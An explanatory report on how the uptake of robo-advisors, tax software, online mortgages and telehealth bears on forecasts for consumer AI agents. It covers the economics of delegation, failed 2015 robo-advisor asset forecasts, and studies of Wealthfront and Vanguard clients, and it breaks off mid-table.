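# What the uptake of robo-advisors and tax software predicts about AI agents

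## What the services automate and how uptake is measured

Robo-advisors, tax software, online mortgages and telehealth let people do by computer or telephone what they once went to a professional's office for. A robo-advisor uses an algorithm to choose and maintain an investment portfolio for a retail client (an individual, not a fund or company). Tax software leads a filer through the return question by question and does the sums. Fintech lenders let borrowers complete a mortgage application entirely online. Telehealth is a medical visit by video or telephone.

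Each of these services has been available for ten years or more (tax software since the 1980s), and each usually saves its customers money or travelling time compared with using a professional. Yet in the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, the older alternatives keep most of the business in several of these markets. Tax professionals sent in 73.9 million of the 139.2 million returns that Americans filed electronically by 24 April 2026, according to the US Internal Revenue Service's *2026 Filing season statistics*. Telehealth accounts for just under 6 percent of primary care bookings, according to EMARKETER's *Telehealth use stabilizes, pressuring brands and providers to stand out*. Robo-advisors have reached 5 to 15 percent of American investors, according to an unsourced estimate in Consumer Decoded's *You've Been Using Agent-Like Capabilities for Decades*.

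Consumer Decoded, a newsletter on consumer behaviour, uses this record to guess how fast consumers will adopt AI agents. The comparison only works if the older service required the same kind of step from its customers as an agent does, and most of the four services did not.

### Delegation, self-service and change of channel

A client who uses a robo-advisor delegates investment decisions, meaning that the program makes them and carries them out on the client's behalf. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advice, describes the usual arrangement in its glossary entry *Robo-Adviser*. The client fills in an online questionnaire about goals, time horizon, income, other assets and tolerance for risk, and the program then creates and manages a portfolio. The SEC notes in its *Investor Bulletin* that in some services the client has "little or no interaction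 with a human being".

Tax software, by contrast, moves work from a professional to the customer, which is called self-service. The filer still collects the documents, enters or imports the figures and works out which questions apply to her. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a Treasury Department notice on the burden of federal paperwork, gives an average of 11 hours 27 minutes per US individual return. That average covers people who hire help as well as people who don't, and it includes recordkeeping and learning about the law, which nobody can hand over completely.

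Telehealth mostly changes how the patient reaches the doctor. CMS, which runs the US public insurance for older and disabled people, defines telehealth visits in its *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) as "routine office visits provided via video" and also counts audio-only calls. A clinician still listens, diagnoses and prescribes. Similarly, an online mortgage applicant types into a web form what she would once have told a loan officer, and the lender still decides whether to lend and at what price. A patient who prefers an in-person visit to a video call may dislike poor sound or want a physical examination, so her choice is no evidence about whether she would let software make decisions.

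Only some of these cases measure willingness to delegate. Robo-advisor uptake does, although a client who chooses a human adviser instead is also delegating. Tax software uptake measures the reverse, because a filer who leaves a paid tax preparer for a software package takes work back. On this reading, the 73.9 million professionally filed returns are some of the best evidence that people will pay to avoid a complicated chore, but they don't show whether people would delegate it to software.

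### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps for a person, such as buying, booking or filing. The law firm Bristows uses the example of renewing car insurance in *Spotlight on agentic AI*. A chatbot can explain what comprehensive cover is and suggest some insurers, while an agent would monitor prices and cover and, if its owner had authorised it, take out the new policy.

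The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), describes agentic AI as a shift "from using tools to delegating outcomes". It found that, as of March 2026, businesses mostly deployed agents within narrow bounds, and that early shopping agents could search, compare and start simple actions but asked the user to confirm. An agent that stops for approval at each step is partly self-service. Not all agents are for consumers. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 13 automate workflows inside companies, 12 are chat applications with tools attached and 5 work mainly through a web browser.

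Having software carry out the steps of a task is also less than delegating the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines delegation to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. A paid tax preparer takes on some of each. Whether an AI agent's maker does is a separate question, and the answer affects the calculations below.

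In tax, the categories can overlap. TurboTax, the leading American tax package, is moving from self-service to delegation. It now has agents that read the customer's documents, interpret them and fill in the form. "And then you validate", an executive explained in Accounting Today's *Intuit infuses Credit Karma, TurboTax with AI agents*. Another product, described in Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return*, opens a professional's tax program, enters the data, runs the diagnostics and passes the result to a second agent for review before an accountant signs off. This agent does work that a preparer's junior used to do, so the market for paid preparers is at least as useful for forecasting its uptake as the market for tax software.

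### User share and volume share

Uptake can mean user share, which is the share of people who use a service at all, or volume share, which is the share of the money, returns, loans or visits that the service handles.

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 patients each see a doctor five times a year, for a total of 5,000 visits. If 400 of them have one visit by video and the other four in person, video has a user share of 40 percent (400 of 1,000 patients) but a volume share of 8 percent (400 of 5,000 visits). A report could accurately call video visits mainstream based on the first figure or marginal based on the second.

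The gap between user share and volume share is wider when volume is measured in money. Suppose the same town has 950 savers with $10,000 each and 50 with $1 million each, for a total of $59.5 million. An investment service that manages the savings of 300 small savers has a user share of 30 percent and a volume share of 5 percent. A service that manages the savings of only the 50 millionaires has a user share of 5 percent and a volume share of 84 percent.

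Many people can use a service that still handles only a small share of the activity. EMARKETER expects 33 percent of US adults to use telehealth in 2026, but telehealth accounts for under 6 percent of primary care bookings (the two figures are not quite comparable, since the first covers every kind of care). Similarly, TechInformed reports survey results from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis showing that 43 percent of US workers said they used AI on the job in January and February 2026, while 5.2 percent of all work hours were spent using it. Bick, Blandin and Deming, who ran the underlying survey, argued in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that the economic impact depends on both the speed and the intensity of adoption. In late 2024 they found that 27 percent of employed respondents had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10 percent had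 used it every workday. The FRED Blog charts the share of workers and the share of hours from their tracker as separate lines.

Measured uptake also depends on the denominator. CMS counts anyone who had at least one telehealth service in the period as a user, then divides by the number of people who had some service that telehealth could have delivered, so patients who saw no doctor are left out. Kyles (2026) reports in *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers* that, by a count of this kind, 23 percent of patients in Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services, used telehealth in 2025. Tax uptake is easier to measure because a household normally files one return a year, so the share of households and the share of returns are nearly the same. Even so, the split between professionals and self-preparers covers only electronic returns and leaves out about 3 million filed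 on paper.

### When delegating pays

A person deciding whether to hand over a task can compare what she gains with what it costs her. Delegating pays when

wH + G > F + wS + pL

Here w is the value of an hour of her time, H the hours saved, and G the gain in quality over doing the job herself. On the other side, F is the fee she pays beyond the cost of doing the job herself, S is the hours she spends on set-up and checking, p is the chance of an error that she must bear, and L is what that error costs.

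In Inverted Passion's *Why AI agents aren't adopted widely*, Paras Chopra, who runs an AI research lab, argues that the value of delegating a task is the work avoided minus the burden of discovery, briefing, supervision, recovery and perceived risk. He concludes that for most tasks in personal life, this burden outweighs the work avoided.

A tax return is a convenient example because official estimates supply some of the numbers. US filers without business income spend an average of about 8 hours and $160 on their returns, according to IRS figures in *Individual Income Tax Compliance Burdens Ease for the New Filing Season* from NTUF, the research arm of an American taxpayers' group. Suppose handing over the return would save one such filer 6 hours. The Treasury Department values all individual filers' 1.948 billion hours at $42.0 billion, or about $21.60 an hour. The other numbers in the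 table are invented.

| | Paid preparer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour, w | $21.60 | $21.60 |
| Hours saved, H | 6 | 6 |
| Gain in quality, G | $20 | $20 |
| Fee, F | $120 | $20 |
| Hours of set-up and checking, S | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of an error she bears, p | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of the error, L | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| **Gains, wH + G** | **$149.60** | **$149.60** |
| **Costs, F + wS + pL** | **$171.60** | **$138.20** |

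At these values, the agent is her best option, followed by doing the return herself and then paying the preparer. The agent's advantage over doing it herself is only $11.40, and it would disappear if the agent's error rate rose from 5 percent to 6 percent.

NTUF values an hour at $45.65, the average private-sector labour cost, which is more than twice the Treasury's figure. If her time is valued at NTUF's rate and nothing else changes, the gains rise to $293.90, the preparer costs her $195.65 and the agent costs her $186.30. Both are worth using, but the agent's $100 advantage in fee shrinks to $9.35 overall, because the extra hour of checking costs her $45.65 and the extra risk costs $45. A low fee gives an automated service less of an advantage than its sellers tend to assume, especially with customers whose time is valuable.

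Part of S is incurred only once, during set-up. Nick Wentz points out in the newsletter Forward Future that the overhead of delegating is harder to justify for smaller or rarer tasks. Suppose an agent for grocery orders takes two hours to set up, then saves 20 minutes per order but needs 5 minutes of checking. At $21.60 an hour, the set-up costs $43.20 and each order saves a net $5.40, so the agent breaks even on the eighth order. A weekly shopper would reach that point in about two months. For a yearly task with the same set-up time and savings, it would take eight years.

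The terms also depend on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list task features that bear on delegation, and two of them correspond to terms in the inequality. Verifiability, or how easily the result can be confirmed as right, governs S. Reversibility governs L. A draft email can be discarded without loss, while a completed share trade may be impossible to undo.

Law and contract decide how much of an error the customer bears. In the UK, a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does to customers as for what an employee does, according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The law is less settled when a consumer's own agent buys the wrong thing, and *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky". In June 2026 the US congressman Bill Foster worried about legal certainty when an agent's payment goes wrong. The Bank Policy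 Institute, a banking lobby group, quotes him in *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). A provider that promised to refund mistakes would cut pL for its customers without improving the software.

The inequality treats S and p as separate numbers, and they are not, since more checking catches more errors. A fuller model comes from Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, who study employees. Their worker chooses d, the probability of giving the task to the AI, and s, the effort spent on checking it. The task succeeds with probability

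(1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

where p_w and p_a are the chances that the worker and the AI get it right alone, and φ(s) is the chance that checking catches an AI error. The first part is the worker doing the job, the second the AI getting it right, and the third the worker catching a mistake and redoing the task correctly. Once the model subtracts the cost of working, checking and redoing, the worker's payoff is a straight line in d. A straight line peaks at one of its ends, so the worker does best to hand over everything or nothing, and a small change in the AI's accuracy or in her own skill at checking can tip her from one to the other.

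In the paper's illustrative example, success gains 8 units and failure loses 6. The worker is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, so delegating without checking lowers the expected result by (8 + 6) × 0.10 = 1.4 units. A worker who never checks will delegate every time if doing the job herself takes more than 1.4 units of effort, even though the AI is less accurate, and never if it takes less. Uptake across a population can still rise slowly because this threshold varies from person to person.

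Neither version includes a term for taste. Some people like choosing their own holidays, and some show algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as or better than a human. Chopra's formula is more realistic in one respect, because it subtracts *perceived* risk. Customers choose based on their own estimate of p, and people who have never used a service have little to base that estimate on.

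## Robo-advisors: the forecasts of 2015 and the results

Of the four services, robo-advisors are the most similar to AI agents, and they attracted the boldest forecasts. In 2015 and 2016, consultants and research firms predicted how much money algorithms would manage by specific dates, which have now passed.

### How a robo-advisor works and what it costs

The research company Morningstar (2025), which reviews the main American robo-advisors, found that their questionnaires for new clients range from a handful of questions to more than a dozen. They typically cover the client's goals, time horizon and investing experience, and whether she would sell if the market fell. The better questionnaires separate her willingness to take risk from her capacity to take it, which depends on her wealth and on how soon she needs the money.

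A robo-advisor uses a customer's answers to a questionnaire to assign her a risk level. E-Trade has six levels, Schwab twelve and Wealthfront twenty. Each level sets a split between shares and bonds, such as 90/10 or 60/40, and the program usually fills it with exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are cheap funds that mostly track a market index. Fidelity's service holds six funds and a little cash, while Schwab's draws on more than 50 funds.

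After that the client has almost nothing to do. Wealthfront, a Californian firm that began as a robo-advisor, describes its service as "fully discretionary", meaning it trades without asking clients first. Most of the trading is rebalancing. Suppose a client puts $10,000 into a 60/40 portfolio, and shares then rise by 25 percent while bonds stay flat. She now has $7,500 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, so shares make up 65.2 percent of the portfolio. Many services rebalance when a holding drifts by about 5 percentage points. Here the program would sell $600 of shares and buy bonds with the money to restore the 60/40 split.

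Many services also offer tax-loss harvesting. If a client buys a fund for $5,000 and it falls to $4,000, the program sells it, records a $1,000 loss that she can use to offset taxable gains elsewhere, and buys a similar fund to keep her invested. The replacement must not be "substantially identical" to the fund sold, or the tax authorities disallow the loss. Much of the benefit comes from delaying tax, since she will owe tax on a larger gain if the new fund recovers and she sells it.

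Morningstar put robo-advisors' median advisory fee at 0.25 percent of assets a year, compared with about 1 percent for a traditional adviser. At those rates, a client with $100,000 would save $750 a year by switching, while a client with $15,000 would save only $112.50, which is little reason to change how one invests. Wealthy clients would save much more, but a simple robo-advisor doesn't answer their tax and estate questions.

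Advertised fees can also mislead. Acorns, which invests its customers' spare change, charges at least $36 a year, or 2.5 percent of its average account of $1,425. Schwab charges no advisory fee on its basic service but keeps between 6 and 30 percent of each portfolio in cash, which earns money for Schwab. It paid $187 million in settlements and fees over how it disclosed this practice.

### The forecasts

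The best-known forecast came from the consultancy A.T. Kearney in June 2015. InvestmentNews' *Most investors likely to use robo-advice* (2015) reported it along with the survey behind it. ThinkAdvisor covered a forecast by Deloitte, and InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015) covered one by Cerulli, a research firm specialising in asset management. *The Robo-Advising Report*, by Business Insider's research arm BI Intelligence, includes another, and Steves' *Will robo-advisory firms survive sharing the market with big banks?* quotes one from the research firm MyPrivateBanking.

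| Forecaster | Date | Method, as reported | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.T. Kearney | June 2015 | Survey of 4,000 consumers with money to invest; share of investable assets rises from 0.5% to 5.6% | $2.2 trillion, US, 2020 |
| Cerulli | November 2015 | Count of existing platforms ($18.7 billion), with growth led by large retail firms | $489 billion, US, 2020 |
| Deloitte | December 2015 | Assumed uptake of 20–30% among Generations X and Y | $5–7 trillion, US, 2025 |
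| BI Intelligence | 2015 or 2016 | Assumed share of about 10% of all managed assets | $8 trillion, worldwide, 2020 |
| MyPrivateBanking | 2016 | Growth from just over $50 billion; no method given | $255 billion, worldwide, 2020 |

The highest figure for 2020 is more than thirty times the lowest, although both cover the whole world.

A.T. Kearney asked its respondents how likely they were to use a robo-advisor. Four percent were extremely likely, 10 percent very likely, 19 percent likely, 36 percent somewhat likely and 31 percent not at all likely. The headline "most investors" depends on counting the "somewhat likely" and on a lopsided scale with four positive options and one negative. Only 20 percent of the sample had heard of robo-advisors, so most were giving an opinion on something they had just learned existed.

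Neither InvestmentNews nor KPMG's *Robo advising* (2016), which reprinted the forecast year by year, explains how A.T. Kearney got from these answers to $2.2 trillion. Robo-advisors would reach 5.6 percent of assets, roughly what the forecast needed, if the 14 percent who were extremely or very likely to join had average wealth and moved 40 percent of it, or if everyone from "likely" upwards joined and moved 17 percent. Neither assumption looks extreme on paper, but two thirds of the likely early adopters already managed their own investments, so the forecast relied on people who had chosen to make these decisions themselves. It also needed half of the $2.2 trillion to come from money that people had not yet invested. BI Intelligence expected people who did not already invest to supply less than 1 percent.

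KPMG surveyed 1,500 bank clients after describing the service to them. More than 75 percent said they were very or somewhat likely to consider it from their bank, but only 22 percent chose "very likely". Some said they would pay 0.8 to 1 percent a year for a rebalanced portfolio of ETFs, several times the going rate. Of all the respondents, 49 percent did not know what an ETF was. KPMG, which was advising banks to enter the market, interpreted the answers as evidence of demand.

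Deloitte based its robo-advisor forecast on an assumed adoption rate, whereas A.T. Kearney used a survey. Deloitte expected Americans to hold $51 trillion in retail investments by 2025, a third of it belonging to Generations X and Y (roughly, people born between the mid-1960s and the mid-1990s). "If you assume 20% to 30% penetration rates", it wrote, the result is $5 to 7 trillion. These figures, as ThinkAdvisor reports them, are inconsistent. A third of $51 trillion is $17 trillion, and 20 to 30 percent of that is $3.4 to 5.1 trillion. To reach the published range, either the two generations would have to put 29 to 41 percent of their money into robo-advisors or older investors would have to supply the difference. Deloitte added that its estimate could be conservative.

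### The results

American robo-advisors held around $440 billion at the end of 2020, or 1.6 percent of a $27.9 trillion retail market, according to Morningstar's *2022 Robo-Advisor Landscape* (2022). A.T. Kearney had forecast that they would hold five times as much.

The total depends heavily on what counts as a robo-advisor. Nearly half of the $440 billion was in Vanguard Personal Advisor Services, a hybrid service whose clients can speak to a human adviser. It held $212 billion at the end of 2020, according to InvestmentNews' *Top 5 largest robo-advisers by AUM*. Without it, the total is about $228 billion. The table scores the forecasts for 2020 against both totals.

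| Forecast for 2020 | US assets including Vanguard's hybrid ($440 billion), as share of forecast | US assets without it ($228 billion), as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A.T. Kearney, $2.2 trillion | 20% | 10% |
| Cerulli, $489 billion | 90% | 47% |
| MyPrivateBanking, $255 billion (worldwide) | 173% | 89% |
| BI Intelligence, $8 trillion (worldwide) | 6% | 3% |

The percentages for the two worldwide forecasts are minimums, because they count only US assets. Even so, BI Intelligence's forecast would have been right only if the rest of the world had held about 17 times as much as the United States.

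A.T. Kearney defined robo-advisors as solely online services, so the second column is the fairer test of its forecast, which does worse there. Cerulli's definition allowed for human contact and named Vanguard, so the first column is the right test of its forecast. Both trillion-dollar forecasts fail under either definition. Among the smaller forecasts, Cerulli's did best if hybrids count, and MyPrivateBanking's probably did best if they don't.

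Deloitte's forecast had five more years to run, but it was no more accurate. Morningstar's 2025 report estimated the robo-advisor market at $634 to 754 billion in 2024, about 2 percent of a retail market that had grown to $36.8 trillion. Robo-advisor assets would have had to grow more than sixfold in one year to reach the bottom of Deloitte's range.

These forecasts were too high even under a broader definition of robo-advisor. Condor, an investment firm that regularly surveys the industry, also counts two companies that automate advice for workplace retirement plans, Edelman Financial Engines and Morningstar Retirement Advice. The Wealth Advisor reports Condor's ranking for December 2023, which places both between Vanguard ($312 billion under management) and Fidelity ($114 billion). If both had managed as much as Vanguard, adding them to the higher 2024 estimate would give about $1.4 trillion,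 still well below A.T. Kearney's forecast for 2020.

Robo-advisors' share of the retail market has also stopped rising. Morningstar's *2023 Robo-Advisor Landscape* (2023) put the industry at about $740 billion in early 2022, or 2.4 percent of the retail market. By 2024 the share was between 1.7 and 2.0 percent. These shares are, if anything, slightly too high, because the retail total covers only households with $100,000 to $5 million, while robo-advisors also hold money for many people with less.

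The latest figures come from single firms. In June 2026, Wealthfront managed $54.3 billion in investment accounts, 33 percent more than a year earlier (Wealthfront, 2026). Much of that increase probably came from rising stock prices. Clients deposited a net $399 million in these accounts that month. At that rate, a year's net deposits would be $4.8 billion, about a third of the year's $13.6 billion increase. The number of clients, a better measure of uptake, rose by 15 percent to 1.49 million.

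When the 2020 deadline arrived, The Globe and Mail's *Waiting for the robo-revolution* (2020) gave two explanations for the shortfall. Matthias Memminger, a partner at the consultancy Bain, said that trusting an algorithm was "a leap of faith" that very few people would take. The newspaper's summary said that the target customers, millennials, did not have much money to invest yet. Experiments on clients are a better guide to which explanation is right than asset totals, which are low whether clients are willing but have only $1,400 or have $1 million but are unwilling.

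### Why Cerulli came closer

Cerulli forecast faster growth than A.T. Kearney, but from a much lower starting point. Going from $18.7 billion to $489 billion in five years requires growth of 92 percent a year, while A.T. Kearney assumed 68 percent. KPMG's reprint of A.T. Kearney's forecast shows the market passing $300 billion in 2016, about 16 times what Cerulli had counted in November 2015. Deloitte thought the market was still under $100 billion, and MyPrivateBanking put the worldwide total at just over $50 billion. A.T. Kearney's forecast was therefore far too high almost from its first year, before reluctance to trust algorithms had much time to affect uptake.

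Tom O'Shea, Cerulli's associate director, expected most of the growth to come from firms that already sold investments directly to the public, such as Schwab and Vanguard, because they were well known to customers and faced few obstacles. He was right. BI Intelligence also expected the incumbents to beat the start-ups, but its forecast was the worst of the five, so knowing which firms would win was little help in estimating how much they would grow.

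The incumbents already held their customers' money, and Vanguard moved many of its customers to its new hybrid service itself. KPMG, citing the trade publication RIABiz, reported that in 2015 almost half of the service's assets had come from one of Vanguard's older programs, which charged 0.70 percent, compared with 0.30 percent for the new service. These clients already had a professional managing their money, but their transfers counted as robo-advisor growth. Cerulli's forecast therefore came close partly because its definition included growth that required hardly anyone to decide to trust an algorithm.

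### What it cost to win a client

The start-ups had to find their clients one at a time. Morningstar's 2022 report called winning clients "a major challenge", above all for stand-alone firms, and cited a 2015 estimate by its analyst Michael Wong that a robo-advisor needed $16 billion to $40 billion under management to be profitable. At a fee of 0.25 percent, $16 billion brings in $40 million a year. With accounts of $15,000, reaching $16 billion takes more than a million clients. When Wong made his estimate, the whole industry held $18.7 billion by Cerulli's count, barely enough for one company to be profitable.

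Wealthfront appears to spend roughly $150 on marketing for each new client. OnlyCFO's *Wealthfront S-1*, a newsletter's reading of the firm's share-offering filing, puts marketing at 11 percent, presumably of revenue, and client retention at about 95 percent a year. Wealthfront (2026) reported revenue of $90.5 million for the three months to April 2026, or $362 million at an annual rate, which implies marketing spending of about $40 million a year. The firm had a net gain of 196,000 clients between June 2025 and June 2026 and, at 95 percent retention, must have replaced another 65,000 or so who left, for a total of about 260,000 new clients.

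Wealthfront can afford this because it earns about $250 a year from its average client. A firm that charges 0.25 percent a year and whose typical client has a $15,000 portfolio would need four years of fees to recover $150, before paying for anything else. Wealthfront also probably spends less than most firms to gain a client, since existing clients refer more than half of its new ones.

It also earns a large part of its money from cash accounts rather than investment advice. These accounts held $44.8 billion of the $99.1 billion on its platform in June 2026, and people use them to earn interest without delegating any investment decisions.

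Schapiro, the founder of Condor's survey, says in Financial Advisor's *RIA Uncovers The Hidden Diversity Among Roboadvisors* that robo-only firms are generally not profitable, but that large brokers such as Vanguard or Schwab can run a robo-advisor at a loss. The service moves customers from accounts they manage themselves into managed ones, which bring in more revenue and which customers keep for longer.

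### Closures and the turn to hybrids

Several financial companies tried to enter the business through acquisitions and then gave up. Northwestern Mutual, an insurer, bought LearnVest in 2015 and closed it three years later. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought FutureAdvisor in the same year and sold its consumer business in 2023. UBS, the Swiss bank, agreed in January 2022 to buy Wealthfront for $1.4 billion and called off the deal that September. Wealthfront has since listed on Nasdaq in an offering that valued it at up to $2.05 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront seeks $485M in IPO as robo platforms vie for younger investors*.

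Banks with millions of customers failed too. J.P. Morgan closed its robo-advisor in December 2023 because of weak demand, and in April 2024 Goldman Sachs sold its own, Marcus Invest, to Betterment, one of the original start-ups. The most likely reason Vanguard, Schwab and Fidelity did better is that their customers had come to them to invest, while banks had to persuade people with a current account or a credit card to start.

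By the end of 2023 the three investment firms together held $507 billion, including $312 billion at Vanguard. Their total was between two thirds and four fifths of Morningstar's estimate for the whole retail market a year later.

Services without any human contact have nearly disappeared. Morningstar's 2025 report found only one left among the providers it covers, and Wealthfront, which employs no financial advisers, fits the description. If only such services counted as robo-advisors, the industry would hold about 0.15 percent of American retail assets.

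Most of the others now let clients talk to a person, often for a higher fee or above a minimum balance. Betterment charges 0.25 percent for its automated service and 0.65 percent for the version with human planners, which requires $100,000. Vanguard's hybrid service has a $50,000 minimum and a fee that starts at 0.30 percent, and clients with more than $500,000 get their own planner. Aron Levine of Bank of America told The Wealth Advisor that the bank's hybrid service was growing faster than its purely digital one.

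Edward Jones, the newest entrant, has drawn the same conclusion. The brokerage, which has a large network of branch advisers, launched its first robo-advisor in August 2026. Shaw (2026) reports in *Why Edward Jones is finally chasing next-gen investors with a hybrid robo* that the firm is building the service around those advisers.

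## Robo-advisors: why clients join, stay or leave

Two explanations for the missed forecasts of 2020 were that few people trust an algorithm with their savings and that the people willing to try had too little money. Researchers have tested both using client account records from Wealthfront and from Vanguard's hybrid service. The Wealthfront records cover the months when it began accepting much smaller accounts, and the Vanguard records cover clients' decisions to quit.

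### A lower minimum at Wealthfront

On 7 July 2015, Wealthfront unexpectedly cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500. In *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, Reher and Sokolinski (2024) examined the firm's weekly deposit records from December 2014 to February 2016 to find out who joined as a result.

The old $5,000 minimum was a serious obstacle for many Americans. It was about 30 percent of the median US household's $17,000 in liquid assets (cash, savings accounts, funds, shares and retirement accounts), and 37 percent of households had less than $5,000 in these assets.

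Reher and Sokolinski divided households into fifths by liquid assets and called the second and third fifths, with $1,000 to $42,000, the middle class. This group made up about 15 percent of Wealthfront's clients before the cut and about 31 percent of those who joined after it. The number of wealthier people joining did not fall. The poorest fifth, with less than $1,000, stayed away, since even the $500 minimum was more than half of their savings.

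A rising share is weak evidence on its own, because Wealthfront was also growing and advertising at the time. Reher and Sokolinski therefore used a difference-in-difference design, which compares how two groups change when a new rule matters to only one of them. Households with more than $42,000 could already afford the old minimum, so the cut should not have affected them, while a television campaign or a rising stock market could have affected everyone. The extra change in the middle class is then the effect of the cut. If 50% of the wealthier clients in the records and 65% of the middle-class clients had joined after the cut, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, which is about what Reher and Sokolinski found.

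The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same course had Wealthfront kept its old minimum. Nobody can observe that directly, but their sign-ups moved together in the months before July 2015 and diverged that month. Advertising doesn't explain the gap. Wealthfront spent up to $3 million a month on ads, nearly all on television, but it spent more in wealthier areas, and the middle-class response was no stronger in states with more advertising.

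The size of the deposits is the clearest evidence that the minimum, rather than the algorithm, had kept people out. Before Wealthfront lowered its $5,000 minimum, more than half of its middle-class clients opened their accounts with exactly that amount. Households with different incomes and savings are unlikely to all want to invest the same sum, so many had probably wanted to invest less and stretched to reach the minimum. A preference for round numbers is an unlikely explanation, because the cluster at $5,000 disappeared as soon as the minimum fell, and most new middle-class clients then deposited less.

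The cut roughly doubled Wealthfront's middle-class clients but increased its total clients by only 13 percent. The offer was also unusually generous. Wealthfront then charged nothing on accounts under $10,000, so most of the new clients paid no fee to have their money managed.

### Whether better investing is enough to explain demand

People might hire an adviser for peace of mind as well as for returns. To see whether returns alone were reason enough, Reher and Sokolinski compared 1,913 portfolios that people had linked to Wealthfront's free advice tool with the portfolios the algorithm would have given them. The algorithm's portfolios had an expected return 2 percentage points a year higher and carried much less of the risk that comes from holding too few companies. The median person had put only 8 percent of their portfolio in broad index ETFs.

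Reher and Sokolinski put these differences into a standard economic model of saving over a lifetime, in which each household invests in whichever way leaves it better off. The model has no term for trust or comfort, but it still came close to the actual share of clients from each wealth group, both before and after the cut.

In the model, the lower minimum did a new middle-class client as much good as a permanent 0.8 percent rise in her spending. Clients over 55 gained the equivalent of 1.7 percent and those under 35 only 0.6 percent, because younger people would soon have saved enough to meet the old minimum. The gain also depends on what a client would have done otherwise. Someone who already held a target-date fund, which shifts from shares to bonds as retirement approaches, would have gained 0.23 percent.

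Jonathan Reuter, a finance professor at Boston College, discussed a 2022 draft of the study, which put the gain at 2 percent. His main objection, in *Discussion of "Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management"* (Reuter, 2022), was that everyone in the deposit records already knew about robo-advisors, trusted them and expected to benefit. Other middle-class households may distrust algorithms or overrate their own investing skill, and a lower minimum doesn't help either group. He also asked why households would recognise that a robo-advisor invests better than they do, but not that a target-date fund does too.

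Reuter was also puzzled that a median deposit of $2,000, from people with about $18,000, could raise welfare by so much. The published estimate is less than half as large as the one he questioned, but his question still applies. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, a 0.8 percent gain is worth $320 a year, while 2 extra percentage points of return on $2,000 is only $40. The rest has to come from lower risk and from larger balances later in life, so the estimate relies on new clients continuing to save as the model predicts. The records are encouraging, with 71 percent of new clients making further deposits and 98 percent keeping their accounts open, but they end less than eight months after the cut.

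In the published paper, Reher and Sokolinski acknowledge the point about selection, writing that their conclusions apply to people interested in fully automated investing and that the effect on participation would be smaller in the general population. Their own data hint at this, since about 45 percent of the people who linked a portfolio to the free tool never became clients, even though it had shown them what the algorithm would do with their money. The model doesn't explain why these people declined, because it assumes that everyone with enough money prefers the algorithm.

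### The laboratory evidence on algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion may be one reason people are slow to join robo-advisors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated it in 2015, in experiments where people chose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm even after seeing how both had performed. It became a common explanation for slow uptake of automated services, but later experiments had less consistent results.

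In 2018 the same three researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers even slightly. Logg and colleagues (2019) found people who valued an algorithm's advice. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the results for investing are also mixed. In one 2022 experiment, investors were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human, while in another that year they had no strong preference.

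Most of these experiments offer a choice between a human and a machine. Lambrecht and colleagues point out that small investors rarely have that choice because human advice is too expensive for them, so their realistic alternative to an algorithm is no advice. The new middle-class clients at Wealthfront were in this position, unlike Vanguard's much wealthier hybrid clients.

### Why clients quit Vanguard's hybrid service

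In *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues studied about 55,000 people who used a service between January 2014 and March 2018 in which an algorithm chose and traded the portfolio, while a human adviser explained the plan and helped with matters such as estate planning.

Vanguard assigned advisers nearly at random to clients wealthy enough to get their own. *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors* (Rossi, 2023), a slide presentation by one of the five researchers, explains that the choice depended on who was free for the first call and how many clients each adviser already had. This is less clean than the ideal experiment, which would randomly give some clients an algorithm and others a human, but it is still useful.

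Some advisers kept more of their clients than others. Greig and colleagues rated each client's adviser by the share of the adviser's other clients who stayed, so the client's own decision could not affect the rating. They then split the advisers into high-retention and low-retention halves. Clients in the two halves had similar wealth and were almost the same age, and advisers had virtually no influence on the portfolios, so any difference in quitting came from something other than investment results.

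In their model, three things can make a client leave an automated service:

- **Discomfort (φ):** the extra return she needs to make up for dealing with an algorithm at all.
- **Pessimism:** a low initial expectation (m₀) of how much more the algorithm will earn than she could earn elsewhere.
- **Uncertainty:** little confidence (τ₀) in that expectation, so that a single bad result changes her mind.

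After one period, she sees the extra return y that the algorithm actually earned, which may be negative. She quits if

φ − [τ₀ / (τ₀ + τ_y)] · m₀ − [τ_y / (τ₀ + τ_y)] · y + ξ ≥ 0

Here τ_y is how much one period's result reveals about the algorithm's quality, and ξ is a random term for everything else that might make her leave. The two middle terms add up to her new expectation, an average of what she first expected and what she has now seen, weighted by her confidence in each. Ignoring ξ, she quits when her discomfort is at least as large as this expectation.

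Suppose a client expects the algorithm to earn 2 percentage points a year more than she could, and will use it only if she expects an advantage of at least 1 point. In the first year it earns 1 point less than she could have. If she gives three quarters of the weight to her first expectation and one quarter to the result, her new expectation is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × (−1) = 1.25 points, so she stays. The table changes one feature of this hypothetical client at a time.

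| Client | Discomfort | First expectation | Weight on first expectation | Expectation after the bad year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | ¾ | 1.25 | Stays |
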